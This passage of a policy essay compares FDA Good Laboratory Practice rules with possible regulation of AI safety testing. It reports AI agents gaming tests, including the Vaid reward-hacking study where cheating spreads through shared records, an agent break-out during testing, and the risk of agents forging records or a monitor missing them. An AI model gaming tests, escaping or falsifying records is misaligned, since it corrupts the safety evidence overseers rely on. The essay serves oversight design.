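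### How the FDA wrote the rule

In 1976, before the trial, the FDA set up a programme to inspect toxicology laboratories. On 19 November that year, a few months after Gross's visits to IBT, it proposed regulations. It gave the public 120 days to comment and held hearings.

About half of the comments came from manufacturers and private laboratories. A letter by POGO, a group that monitors the US government, quotes the FDA's replies. Some commenters said the agency had no legal authority to make such rules or to tell laboratories what records to keep. Donald Kennedy, by then the FDA's commissioner, answered that existing law and court decisions gave it enough authority. Others said small laboratories could not afford to comply. Kennedy agreed that testing would become more expensive but thought better data was worth the expense.

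More than 100 comments opposed the proposal that every laboratory should have a quality assurance unit, a group that checks a study without taking part in it. Critics said this would drive small laboratories out of business and interfere with the judgement of scientists and managers, but Kennedy kept it. He also rejected more than 20 requests to exempt whole classes of product, such as medical devices, because he saw no reason to accept less assurance of safety for some classes than for others. The rule did exempt exploratory studies, the early research into whether a substance is useful.

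The FDA published the final rule on 22 December 1978, and it came into force on 20 June 1979. Each study must have a written plan and one director responsible for the whole study. The laboratory must write down its standard procedures and store the original data where people can find it. A quality assurance unit inspects each study while it is under way and reports any serious problem at once.

The FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations* (1984) describes two kinds of inspection. Inspectors visit each laboratory every two years to see whether it follows the procedures, and they audit individual studies by comparing the final report with the original data. At IBT, a signed plan for an 18-month study and dated records of each death would have made it much harder to hide that the study had stopped after 14 months. A determined forger could still fake the records, but they would all have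 to be consistent, and more colleagues could notice.

Very little of this requires the inspector to be a better scientist than the people in the laboratory. Someone who couldn't design a cancer study can still check whether a mouse listed in the report in June had died in March. The objection that officials know too little about AI is therefore weaker against rules about keeping honest records.

In 1980 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, put forward its own principles of GLP, giving other countries a model to follow. The trade magazine Contract Pharma describes them as very close to the FDA's, except that they also applied to pesticides and industrial chemicals, which the EPA regulates in the United States.

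### What it cost

The best-known figure for the cost of GLP comes from one person. At briefings in May 1979, someone asked the FDA how the rule had affected the price of toxicology studies. The FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations Management Briefings, Post Conference Report, Aug 1979* (1979) records the reply. The president of a large contract laboratory had said that a chronic rat study, which follows the animals for much of their lives, cost about $80,000 three years earlier and now cost closer to $250,000. The president attributed half of the increase to GLP, 30% to larger numbers of animals, and 20% to inflation.

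On these figures, GLP added about $85,000 to each study, slightly more than doubling its cost. But the person who made the estimate ran a business that had to comply with the rule. The rule had also not yet come into force, so the figure may include the one-off expense of preparing for it. The FDA had no estimate of its own for comparison.

Later official estimates cover the whole industry, but only for changes to the rule. In 1984 the FDA expected a set of relaxations to save laboratories and sponsors about $24.7 million a year, more than half of it from simpler quality assurance, though it called its estimates imprecise. In 2016, after almost forty years of GLP, it proposed making the rule stricter again. In its summary of that proposal, *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies*, the FDA estimated the cost at about $51.9 million a year but said it lacked the information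 to quantify the benefits, so it could not estimate how much bad data the stricter rule would prevent.

### The compliance record and the relaxation

By the end of the 1982 fiscal year, the FDA had evaluated reports of 710 laboratory inspections. In 72% of them, it found few or no substantial deviations from the rule. In 23%, it found minor to significant deviations that the laboratory could correct voluntarily, and in 4%, or roughly 28 inspections, it found major deviations that the laboratory had to correct by a deadline. The agency concluded that its programme had met its objectives, and it now believed that the problems it had found before 1976 had been "the exception rather than the rule".

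The first conclusion is plausible, but the figures can't prove it. The FDA had no comparable numbers from before 1976, so nobody can tell how much the laboratories improved. The laboratories knew inspectors were coming, and some inspections took place before the rule was in force. Finding the procedures in order also doesn't establish that every result is true.

The second conclusion depends on whether one counts laboratories or tests. The FDA listed 475 laboratories in 1984, so a handful of bad ones would be an exception. But if the estimates of IBT's size are even roughly right, that one laboratory did more than a third of the private testing in the country, so much of the work could have been worthless even if most laboratories were honest.

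The FDA took the good results as a reason to loosen the rule. The changes it proposed in 1984 included letting quality assurance staff choose which phases of a study to inspect and letting laboratories put off the full chemical analysis of a substance until after the first safety tests. Many substances fail those tests, and the analysis often cost far more than the tests themselves. The FDA's final rule, *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations* (1987), reports that the proposal drew 33 comments, 19 of them from manufacturers, and that most were in favour. The agency gave way to some objections and kept the study director's duty to make sure that staff verify the data, which it had wanted to drop.

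These sensible savings left the main structure of independent checks, original records and inspections in place. Laboratories that also tested pesticides saved less, because the EPA's version of GLP was still stricter.

### Fraud under GLP

GLP did not end fraud. In March 1991 the EPA announced that it was investigating Craven Laboratories, a Texas pesticide-testing company, for falsifying data. Craven had worked for 262 companies. Its owner and 14 former employees pleaded guilty or were found guilty. Prosecutors had also charged the head of the quality assurance unit, whose job was to catch falsified data. According to Monsanto, one of the affected companies, a pesticide industry task force had noticed the irregularities first.

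In 2024 the FDA warned medical device manufacturers that it was seeing an increase in unreliable data from outside testing laboratories, including many in China and India. It also sent warning letters to two Chinese laboratories. In 2025 it said it would reject all study data from both, after finding falsified or otherwise invalid results in applications.

The FDA still relies on laboratories' documented compliance with GLP when it decides whether to accept their data, so a laboratory that forges its documents well can deceive it. Inspectors come every two years and see only a small part of the work. But there are now original records to check, and the agency expects to check them. Without figures for how much fraud goes undetected, nobody can say how many laboratories this deters.

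### Acting before or after a scandal

Lowinger's testimony and the MER 29 case gave the FDA good reason to worry in the 1960s, but no laboratory rule followed. The scandal that led to GLP emerged in the mid-1970s, when the agency sent people to look at original records. The FDA already had inspectors and a legal basis for acting on what they found. Had it waited for visible harm to patients, it might have waited much longer, because the damage from a badly tested chemical can take decades to appear and is hard to trace to one study.

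The same legal basis let the FDA move quickly afterwards, from its first proposal to a rule in force in just over two and a half years. But a broader drug reform bill that passed the Senate in 1979 never became law. A government without an agency with comparable powers over AI companies would first have to persuade its legislature to grant them, perhaps in the middle of an emergency.

There is still a case for acting late. The FDA wrote its rule after seeing how laboratories had gone wrong, and it could draw on long experience of how to run an animal study properly. AI developers have much less agreement about how to contain or test a model. But the FDA later admitted that it had proposed the rule in November 1976 without complete information on how severe and widespread the problems were. It found parts of the rule too strict and relaxed them eleven years after the proposal. Legislators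 responding to the Hugging Face break-in are in a similar position, with one well-documented failure and only a rough idea of how common such failures are.

How long regulators can safely wait depends on whether the damage can be undone. They could order companies to repeat IBT's studies, but most of the replacement pesticide tests were still missing seven years after the first inspection. An AI company that discovered a serious flaw in a model after using it to build several successors would have a harder job, because it might not know which of its later work to repeat.

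## Which laboratory work GLP covers, and what a similar line would mean for AI

GLP covers only some of a drug company's laboratory work. Whether it applies to a study depends on why the company is running it, so the same experiment can be exempt when run for one purpose and open to inspection when run for another. AI companies also run some tests to learn what a model can do and others to show that it is safe to release, and a regulator could try to separate these by purpose too.

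### The scope rule

GLP applies only to studies that meet two conditions. First, the study must be about safety. The FDA defines a nonclinical laboratory study as an experiment, for example in animals or cells, that tests a product's safety under laboratory conditions. The definition excludes trials on people and exploratory studies, such as work on a substance's physical and chemical properties.

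Second, the company must use the study, or plan to use it, to support an application for permission to research or sell the product. The eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, still contained this condition in *§ 58.1 Scope* (1978) in June 2026. In 2016 the FDA explained that the condition covers any study a company runs with the intent that it may support an application. A company that hasn't decided whether to use a study this way should therefore follow GLP from the start, because it can't write the study plan afterward.

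Permission to research includes the approval a company needs before it first tests a drug on people, so GLP applies well before the drug goes on sale. But it covers only the safety evidence behind a decision the regulator has to make.

### Borderline cases

Laboratories and manufacturers asked the FDA about 300 questions at the May 1979 briefings. The answers, in the agency's *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations Management Briefings* (1979), show how the limits of GLP coverage work in practice.

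Someone asked the FDA whether a company that runs an acute toxicity test, a 90-day study and a two-year study on the same product must follow GLP only for the two-year study. The FDA replied that GLP coverage depends on a study's purpose, regardless of its length. An acute test looks for harm soon after animals receive a substance. Early in its research, a company may run one on each of several candidate drugs to pick the most promising, and GLP does not apply. If the company later runs the same test on the chosen drug to estimate its safety, and means to send the FDA the results, GLP applies in full. Even a two-year study is exempt if the company is developing the product for a foreign market and will never apply to the FDA.

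A company therefore can't avoid GLP by choosing a shorter or simpler test. But the line depends on the company's plans, which an inspector can't observe directly.

Whether GLP applies also depends on the work being done, not on where it sits in the organisation. A basic research division is not subject to inspection if it provides no service to the safety-testing unit. If a chemistry laboratory analyses samples for a safety study, GLP applies only to the people and procedures involved in that analysis. University laboratories asked for special consideration, but the FDA expected them to comply to the same degree as industry, because decisions about a product's safety are equally important wherever the data come from.

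Range-finding studies are small preliminary studies that help a laboratory choose the doses for the main study. They are exempt from the rules on how to conduct a study if the laboratory labels them properly, but the company must still include them in its application. The company must submit every study of the product and state which ones did not comply with GLP, so it may not run a test several times and submit only the most favourable result.

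The FDA gives the exempt studies a limited role as evidence. In its view, a technically bad study can never establish that a product is free of risk, but it may reveal an unsuspected hazard. The agency therefore takes note of signs of toxicity even in studies that did not follow GLP.

Some exemptions have little to do with how dangerous the product is. GLP does not cover engineering tests of whether a medical device works, although the FDA acknowledged that a device failure can endanger patients. It also does not cover safety studies of cosmetics because, according to the FDA's *1981 Questions & Answers* (1981), companies do not carry out these studies to support an application for a permit.

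### What the laboratory must do

When GLP covers a study, the written plan, or protocol, sets out the purpose, the methods, the steps to control bias, the statistics the laboratory will use and the records it will keep. The study director signs and dates it. The plan can change later if the director signs the change and the laboratory records the reason. This makes it harder to look at the results first and then choose the measure that makes the product look good.

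The study director is also responsible for interpreting the results. The director doesn't have to check every observation personally, but must make sure that staff record unforeseen problems when they happen and correct them. The FDA does not allow a study to have two directors at once, because it would then be unclear who is responsible.

The quality assurance unit can be one person, who need not be a scientist. Besides inspecting studies, the unit keeps a master schedule of all the laboratory's GLP studies and compares each final report with the raw data, the original records of what staff observed. A long study can contain several hundred thousand observations, so the FDA suggested tracing a random sample. FDA inspectors do not routinely read the unit's findings, although they can check that its inspections took place. This probably helps staff to be frank but also hides some known problems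 from the regulator.

Staff must date and initial their entries in the raw data. If they correct a mistake, they must keep the original entry legible and give a reason for the change. The FDA applied the same principle to computers as early as 1979. One questioner proposed a system in which technicians would type the day's results into a temporary file, a scientist would correct any errors, and the data would then move to a permanent file. The system would log changes to the permanent file but not to the temporary one. The FDA rejected this because someone could tamper with the temporary file.

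When the study ends, the laboratory puts the records in an archive run by a named person. It generally has to keep them for two years after the FDA approves the product or five years after the company submits the results, whichever is shorter. That is long enough to inspect a recent application, but not to investigate a harm that takes decades to appear.

FDA inspectors may examine the laboratory and copy its records. If a laboratory refuses, the FDA will not consider its study in support of an application, though the company must still submit the results. This gives foreign laboratories a reason to allow inspections, even though the FDA has no authority to inspect abroad. The agency can also disqualify a laboratory, but only if violations have damaged the validity of its studies and milder measures have failed or probably would.

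The FDA normally announces routine inspections, and Armstead (2026), in *EPA Good Laboratory Practice Program Regulatory Update*, advised laboratories to rehearse for EPA inspections. In 2016 the FDA said that limited resources kept the number of inspections down and that it looked to companies and laboratory managers to help make the data reliable. The laboratory's own employees therefore do most of the checking in GLP.

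### Checks on studies labelled non-GLP

The obvious way to evade GLP is to call a safety study exploratory. The FDA's *Part III*, a set of instructions for its inspectors, tells them to check whether several of the studies that a laboratory has labelled non-GLP really are. At a contract laboratory, they also ask who decides which studies get that label. A laboratory that disagrees with an inspector can appeal to the agency's district office and then to headquarters.

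This check can miss exempt studies because they do not have to appear on the master schedule, and an inspector who starts from the schedule may never learn that they exist. The company's duty to submit every study of the product is meant to prevent this, but it depends on the company's honesty, so an inspector is more likely to catch a false label than a missing study.

### An AI company with three kinds of test

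To draw the same line for AI, a government would first have to create something like the application that companies submit to the FDA. For example, a law could require AI companies to send a regulator a safety report before releasing a frontier model, and allow the regulator to delay the release if the evidence is inadequate.

Suppose a company begins work on a new model by training 40 small ones with different methods and comparing how well they write code and find weaknesses in software. This is like screening candidate drugs and would be exempt. Once the company has an early version of the full model, its testers try out a hacking evaluation on it to see how much time and how many attempts each task needs. This is a range-finding study, which the testers could run as they liked, but they would have to disclose the results. Finally, the company runs the full evaluation on the finished model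 and uses the results to argue that release is safe. All the GLP duties would apply to this last stage.

| Work at the AI company | Closest case under GLP | Do the conduct rules apply? | Does the regulator get the results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing 40 small experimental models | Screening candidate drugs | No | No |
| Pilot of the hacking evaluation | Range-finding study | No | Yes |
| Full evaluation for the release decision | Safety study for an application | Yes | Yes |
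| Engineers running the computers for the full evaluation | Laboratory that analyses samples for a safety study | Yes, for that work | Yes, as part of the evaluation |
| Tests of a model that will never leave the company | Product with no application to the FDA | No | No |

The protocol for the full evaluation would state in advance how many attempts the model gets, which tools it can use, and what score the company would consider dangerous, so the company could not quietly raise that score after seeing the results. The company would also have to identify what it tested. GLP requires laboratories to establish the identity and composition of each batch of a substance, and the equivalent for AI would include the weights, the model's standing instructions and any safeguards around it. A company that trained the model for another two weeks after the evaluation would have to explain why the results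 still applied.

The duty to disclose every test may be even more valuable for AI than it is for drugs, because an AI evaluation is much easier to repeat than a two-year rat study. Suppose a model shows a dangerous ability in 70% of test runs. A single run would miss it 30% of the time. If the company could run the evaluation five times and report only the best result, the chance of at least one reassuring run would be:

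1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

The regulator would then see a clean result 83% of the time. If it saw all five runs, it would usually find three or four failures.

However, lawmakers should not copy the FDA's categories word for word. Checking whether a filter blocks requests for help with hacking is an engineering test, similar to the device tests that GLP leaves out. But a company may be relying on that filter to make a capable model safe to sell, so an AI rule would have to treat the test as safety evidence.

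The line between exploration and safety testing is also less stable in AI, because the same hacking evaluation can guide training and later appear in a safety report. Under the FDA's reading of intent, any evaluation that might end up in the report should follow the rules from the beginning, which could bring much of a company's routine testing under them. But the EPA's GLP rule for chemicals exempts exploratory studies of whether a test method has any potential use, according to the eCFR. Under a similar clause, AI companies could still develop new evaluations freely. Computers can also keep logs automatically, so the added cost might be smaller than the large increase that one laboratory president attributed to GLP, though independent checks of the logs would still cost money.

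### Good records of a poor test

GLP makes it more likely that a report accurately describes what happened in the laboratory, but it doesn't make the experiment a good one. The FDA told its inspectors in 1981 not to comment on a study's scientific merits, and it told quality assurance staff they were not expected to second-guess the science. Scientists at the agency's headquarters judge the merits separately.

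An AI regulator could end up with excellent records of evaluations whose meaning experts dispute. For ExploitGym, a quality assurance unit could have confirmed that the agents attempted every task, but it would not have had to ask whether including so many apparently impossible tasks encouraged the agents to cheat.

So the regulator would need its own experts as well as inspectors. Accurate records would at least give those experts evidence to assess, and they could reach a different conclusion from the company's.

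### Hazards of the research itself

GLP is also a poor model for containing danger inside the laboratory. In 1981 the FDA told a questioner that laboratories did not have to lock up the substances they were testing, but did have to keep accurate records of them. A similar rule for AI would require a company to record which weights it tested, without requiring it to protect them from theft.

A few GLP provisions do reduce hazards, such as the requirement to isolate studies that involve infectious agents. But laboratories that handle the deadliest pathogens also work under separate biosafety measures, which protect staff and the public. Containment is a different aim from good record-keeping, and the two can conflict. In 2016 the FDA suggested that some GLP requirements might not suit these laboratories and might need modification.

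A GLP-style rule might have helped with the Hugging Face break-in, but only as a side effect of protecting test results. Agents that cheat on a test make its results unreliable, so the study director would have had to record and correct the problem, and the quality assurance unit would have had to tell managers at once. This might have led OpenAI to stop the testing after the alert in June. But if the agents had broken out without affecting their scores, the rule would not have required anyone to act.

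It also might not have applied to the internal-only model, because OpenAI would have had no application to support.

### Models that never face an application

An AI model used only inside the company that built it is in the same position as a cosmetic under GLP. The company may test the product's safety, and the results may matter a great deal, but it doesn't have to submit them to a regulator. The FDA's most effective threat is to refuse a study's data, and that threat doesn't work when no data has to be submitted.

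A law could solve this by requiring a safety report before internal deployment as well as before release. This would resemble GLP, because the FDA already requires safety evidence before a company first tries a drug on people. Internal deployment is a similar first exposure, since staff give the AI model access to the company's code and computers. The comparison is imperfect because a drug in a laboratory does not act on its own, whereas OpenAI's agents misbehaved during training, before any such report would have been due.

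Alternatively, a law could require companies to keep honest records of their internal tests, and fine those that didn't, without requiring them to submit an application. The regulator would then lack the FDA's simplest source of leverage, and would have to look for violations rather than wait for companies to come to it, as the FDA can.

### When AI agents run the tests

GLP was designed for laboratories where people make the observations and sign for them. At AI companies, agents already run many experiments, and they could take over much of the safety testing. If agents falsify results, the company may submit bad evidence even though no person meant to deceive the regulator.

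In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied how cheating spreads among agents that can see one another's work. The 17 experiments used six frontier models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it took part in. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution would fail that test. The instructions forbade the agents to tamper with the tests or write code specially to fit them. An agent could act honestly by submitting code that failed the faulty test or by stopping to report the fault. It cheated if it wrote code that gave the wrong answer the test expected.

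When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record, which showed the code that teammates had submitted and whether an automatic check had accepted it. In the first round, 33% cheated even though the record was still empty. The difference came from one sentence in the team's instructions, stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With that sentence added to their instructions, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams after Vaid removed it.

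Seeing a successful cheat had a much larger effect. Among agents that saw a cheat the check had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The effect could also carry over to a new problem. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat started another problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. A fresh agent working only from the first agent's notes was barely affected.

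Catching cheats did not stop cheating from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves. In another, Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat. Copying fell from 96% to 68%, so most agents still cheated.

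How well warnings worked depended heavily on their timing. With one cheater in an unlabelled record and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After one honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 12 did, and after two warnings, 2 did. But in a separate experiment where the record marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Vaid also built 12 networks, each with 256 agents, including one planted cheater. Every agent could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so cheating that spreads does not always last.

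These were programming tasks, and it is unknown how often agents would cheat in a real safety evaluation. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, in 14 of the 17. Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The results suggest that cheating can spread quickly through a shared record and that testing one agent alone may not reveal it.

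The findings favour checks during the study over a review at the end for a GLP-style rule. By the time a quality assurance unit compared the final report with the raw data, one cheat that had been accepted could have affected hundreds of other results. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before then.

The findings also make raw data harder to handle. GLP requires laboratories to keep mistakes legible so that inspectors can see what happened, but an agent that reads about a cheat may copy it, even if the record shows that a reviewer rejected it. A company could keep the full record in an archive open to inspectors but not to working agents. Vaid did not test whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record would stop them from spreading, but removing them seems worth trying.

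The archive would need protection from the agents, because an AI agent could forge a consistent set of records far faster than the staff at Industrial Bio-Test did. The FDA's 1979 objection to the temporary file applies more strongly here. A separate system should log the agents' actions as they happen, and the agents should not be able to edit the log.

It is less clear who could serve as the quality assurance unit. GLP requires people who took no part in the study, and a second copy of the same model may or may not count as independent. Vaid's reviewer ran on the same model as the agents it checked and still rejected nearly every cheat, so a copy can be useful. But the cheats in that experiment broke a rule that the reviewer had no reason to ignore. If a flaw in training made the model tend to overlook a certain kind of failure, the agent running the test and the agent checking it would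 probably share the flaw, and the company would need a different model or a person to find it.

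## What is gained and lost by leaving discovery unregulated

Drug companies and universities have done exploratory research outside GLP for more than forty years. This freedom has kept early research cheap and fast, but other laboratories often cannot repeat the results. Regulators leave researchers much less freedom in some other fields, such as work on dangerous viruses, where a mistake can hurt people before any product exists.

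### What drug discovery gains

A drug company starts with far more compounds than it could test properly. The American industry's trade association has long used the rule of thumb that for every drug that reaches the market, companies screen 5,000 to 10,000 compounds, take about 250 into laboratory and animal testing, and try about five in people. These figures are rough, and the industry has an interest in stressing how hard its work is. But even if they are off by several times, most candidates drop out long before GLP would apply.

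Suppose quality rules added $10,000 (an invented figure) to the cost of working on each compound. If the rules applied to all of the first 5,000 compounds, they would add $50 million to the cost of each successful drug. If they applied only to the 250 that go on to further testing, they would add $2.5 million. Nearly all the extra money would go toward keeping careful records of compounds the company was about to discard.

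This would affect small organisations most. The economic analysis for the FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies; Proposed Rule* (2016) estimated that stricter GLP rules could cost dental-equipment makers with fewer than ten workers between 1.87% and 8.94% of their annual sales, though the agency didn't know how many of them ran such studies. A university laboratory has no product sales to cover such costs. A graduate student there can test an idea about a protein within weeks because nobody has to set up a quality assurance unit first.

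There is also a scientific argument for loose standards early on. Kane and Kimmelman (2021) point out in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?* that medicine has a limited supply of skilled people, tissue samples and laboratory animals. If every early experiment had to meet a much stricter statistical test, researchers would need larger samples and could try fewer ideas. Clinical trials can weed out a treatment that doesn't work, but they can't correct the mistake of dropping a good one too soon. That mistake may last longest in neglected diseases and childhood cancers, where few competing laboratories are likely to pick the idea up.

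### Results that other laboratories could not repeat

In 2011 scientists at the German drug company Bayer compared published findings with the company's own attempts to build on them. In response to a questionnaire, 23 laboratory heads supplied data on 67 early projects, 47 of them on cancer. The published data fully matched Bayer's own in only 20–25% of the projects. In almost two thirds, the discrepancies delayed the project or, more often, ended it.

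A year later Begley and Ellis reported a worse result from Amgen, an American biotechnology company. Over a decade its scientists had tried to confirm 53 "landmark" papers and succeeded with six. When an attempt failed, they tried to contact the original researchers, exchange materials and repeat the experiment under those researchers' direction, occasionally in the original laboratory. Amgen had chosen papers that described something completely new, so its scientists expected some to fail, but not as many as 47.

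The best-known evidence that cancer research was hard to reproduce came from Bayer and Amgen, but outsiders could not check or reproduce either company's work. Kane and Kimmelman note that the companies did not formally define reproducibility, name the experiments or explain how they had repeated them.

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology was an open attempt to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers published between 2010 and 2012. For each paper, the team wrote a detailed plan that other scientists had to approve before work began, and it hired independent laboratories to run the experiments. It managed to repeat only 50 of them, from 23 papers. Those 50 experiments covered 158 separate effects, such as a drug shrinking a tumour or lengthening survival.

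*Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) compared the results of original experiments and their repeats in seven ways. Where the original paper had found a positive effect, the median effect in the repeats was 85% smaller. If the original results had been accurate, about 87% of the repeats should have found a statistically significant effect in the same direction, but only 43% did. Another 7% found a significant effect in the opposite direction. Repeats counted as successful if they passed at least three of five tests, and they did so for 40% of the positive effects and 80% of the findings of no effect.

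A failed repeat doesn't prove the original was wrong. The second laboratory may have made a mistake, or the result may depend on some detail that nobody thought important. Erkki Ruoslahti, a co-author of one of the studies that did not hold up, said that other scientists had reproduced the results many times (Medical Xpress, 2021). He had also founded a company that was testing the same compound on people with pancreatic cancer. Before the project reported, the biologist Mina Bissell had warned in *The risks of the replication drive* (2013) that the push to repeat findings could shelve promising research and unfairly damage careful scientists. Some experiments take years of practice, and a contract laboratory that fails at one may simply lack the skill.

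This objection has some force for any single experiment, but it explains the overall pattern less well. If the repeats had differed from the originals only by chance, about half the effects should have been larger, but 92% were smaller. The project also found no consistent sign that contract laboratories did worse than others.

The experiments the team never managed to repeat are just as informative. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports that the data needed to plan a repeat was public for only 4 of the 193 experiments. *What have we learned?* (Rodgers and Collings, 2021) adds that none of the 193 was described in enough detail to write a protocol, and that for 32% of them the original researchers gave no help or never replied. Some of these researchers may have had good records and declined to share them, but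 an outsider can't tell that apart from having no records. A GLP-style rule would address this part of the problem most directly.

The newest large study suggests that failures to replicate extend beyond fashionable topics and famous journals. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative (2026), in *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science*, repeated experiments from Brazilian laboratories that used one of three common methods. A committee accepted 90 repeats of 45 experiments as valid. Between 20% and 44% of the experiments replicated, depending on the measure, and the differences between groups were a median of 58% smaller in the repeats than in the originals. The laboratories doing the repeats often departed from their own plans, which may explain some of the failures.

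None of these projects repeated GLP studies, so we can't use them to tell how much more often regulated research replicates. The nearest figure comes from FDA inspections between 2007 and 2012, which found serious violations in 2% to 12% of cases each year. But passing an inspection doesn't mean that others could reproduce the results.

### What the errors cost, and who pays

The best-known estimate of the bill comes from Freedman, Cockburn and Simcoe (2015), in *The Economics of Reproducibility in Preclinical Research*. They took existing studies of four kinds of error, in study design, materials, laboratory methods and data analysis. If the errors all occurred in the same studies, at least 18% of preclinical research would be irreproducible. If they never overlapped, the figure could reach 88.5%. The midpoint is about 53%, which they rounded down:

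$56.4 billion of US preclinical research a year × 50% ≈ $28 billion

Across the full range of error rates, the estimate could be anywhere from $10 billion to $50 billion. Stefano Bertuzzi, who then led the American Society for Cell Biology, told WGBH (*Costs of Slipshod Research Methods May Be in the Billions*, 2015) that the $28 billion total counted fatal flaws, such as contaminated cells, together with minor ones, such as vaguely described methods. A vague description is a nuisance, but the finding may still be sound. Freedman agreed that not all of the $28 billion was wasted.

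Even taken at face value, the estimate is weak support for compulsory quality control. Freedman and his colleagues argue that better practices might recover half of the money, about $14 billion a year, and that this would far exceed the cost. But they also cite an estimate, from clinical research, that compulsory quality control would add 15% to 25% to spending. On $56.4 billion, that is $8.5 billion to $14.1 billion, so the savings might barely cover the cost. There is also no good evidence that the rules would prevent half of the errors.

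Most of this loss falls on the research system, because somebody usually catches the mistake before a patient takes the drug. According to Freedman and colleagues, drug companies typically repeat an academic finding before they start human trials, and each repetition takes 3 to 24 months and costs $500,000 to $2 million. They do this without a regulator requiring it, because they would otherwise spend far more on a drug that doesn't work. Bayer and Amgen discovered how unreliable the literature was through checks they were already doing.

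Kane and Kimmelman work out how much checking is left to do. They start with the 17 replication studies that the cancer project finished and count about eight as successes, which is 47%. If every one of the 50 papers in their count that the project failed to deal with fully also counts as a failure, the figure is 16%. They then assume that one idea in ten is right and that 99% of the ideas that researchers reject deserve it. Out of 1,000 ideas, 100 of them right, early research would have these results:

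| Share of promising findings that are real | Ideas that go forward | Right | Wrong | Good ideas lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47% | 196 | 92 | 104 | 8 |
| 16% | 600 | 96 | 504 | 4 |

Under these assumptions, early research loses few good ideas but passes on many bad ones. That is tolerable if the next stage is good at rejecting them. The 99% figure is a guess, because the replication projects retested published successes and nobody has retested the ideas that researchers abandoned.

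The next stage does sometimes fail. Begley and Ellis found that some of the irreproducible papers had led to clinical studies, in which patients probably took treatments that could not help them. In research on ALS, a fatal nerve disease, one institute retested more than 100 potential drugs in mice and found that none worked. According to Errington and colleagues, eight of those had already failed in clinical trials with thousands of participants. The trials took up some of the little time these patients had left. But GLP safety studies are meant to catch toxic drugs before human trials, so an unreliable claim that a drug works does not automatically expose patients to a drug that hasn't been tested for toxicity.

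### Voluntary standards

The usual response to the reproducibility problem has been to encourage voluntary improvements in research practice. Freedman and colleagues point to the bodies that set technical standards for the internet, where companies agreed on common rules because they all benefited. Over 100 journals have signed up to reporting guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. In 2021 EQIPD, a European partnership of drug companies and universities, published a more comprehensive quality system with 18 core requirements that any laboratory can adopt.

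The weak point of voluntary quality checks is that many laboratories do not use them. Laboratories grow human cells in long-lasting lines, and estimates suggest that between 15% and 36% of these lines are contaminated or mislabelled. A test costs about $200. For a typical four-year grant of $450,000, buying sound cells and testing them annually would cost about $1,000, yet only a third of laboratories usually test. Freedman and colleagues also call compliance with reporting guidelines disappointing. *Reproducibility2020*, a 2017 progress report on efforts to improve reproducibility, found that very few steps in the research process had widely used quality checks.

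Laboratories most likely skip the test because they would have to pay for it, while the losses from using the wrong cells fall on others. A researcher with the wrong cells can still publish, and the company that tries to build on the paper loses the money. If laboratories skip a precaution that costs 0.2% of a grant, AI companies in a close race are unlikely to take much more expensive ones voluntarily, at least where the harm would fall on outsiders.

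### Bisphenol A and the value of unregulated evidence

Research outside GLP can also find dangers that the official studies miss. Bisphenol A, a chemical used in hard plastics and the linings of food cans, can act like the hormone oestrogen. In a 2008 draft assessment, the FDA concluded that the amounts people get from food were safe. It relied mainly on large industry-funded studies that followed GLP, and gave little weight to many academic studies that had found effects in animals at much lower doses. The agency's scientific advisers criticised this choice later that year.

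In 2009 a group of academic scientists, including John Peterson Myers and Frederick vom Saal, argued that regulators were treating GLP as a mark of good science when it mainly guarantees good records. In their view, the industry studies' methods were too crude to detect subtle hormonal effects. Rochelle Tyl, who had led the main GLP studies, defended them on the grounds that they used many animals, a wide range of doses and the route by which people take in the chemical, while many of the academic experiments were small, tested only one or two doses, or injected the chemical.

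US agencies then tried to settle the matter through a joint project, CLARITY-BPA. Government scientists ran a large GLP study on rats, while academic laboratories used their own methods to examine animals from the same programme without knowing the doses. When the main results came out in 2018, the FDA saw few effects and reaffirmed that the authorised uses were safe. Several of the academic scientists saw harm at the lowest dose. Sharing the animals had removed one source of disagreement, but the two sides still disagreed about which measurements mattered and whether a low dose could have effects that a higher one did not.

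European regulators reached the opposite conclusion. In 2023 the EU's food safety agency, relying heavily on academic research, cut the daily amount of the chemical it considers tolerable by a factor of 20,000. The EU has since banned the chemical from most food packaging. Some other European authorities thought the new limit was too strict.

Neither camp has shown that regulators should always prefer one kind of study. Regulators who ignore everything outside GLP may miss a hazard that only a specialist laboratory would think to look for, but given the replication results, accepting every academic finding would be just as careless. A sensible regulator would treat a hazard reported by exempt research as a reason to commission a better study. The same reasoning supports leaving room for outside researchers to test AI models in unofficial ways, and having regulators read what they find.

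### Genes and pathogens

Errors in drug discovery are tolerable because a substance in a freezer hurts nobody while scientists argue about it. But microbes can infect the people who work with them and then spread to others. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer, died of smallpox after working in a building in Birmingham, England, that also housed a smallpox laboratory. Investigators never settled how the virus had reached her. No product was involved, so a rule that began at the point of sale would not have applied.

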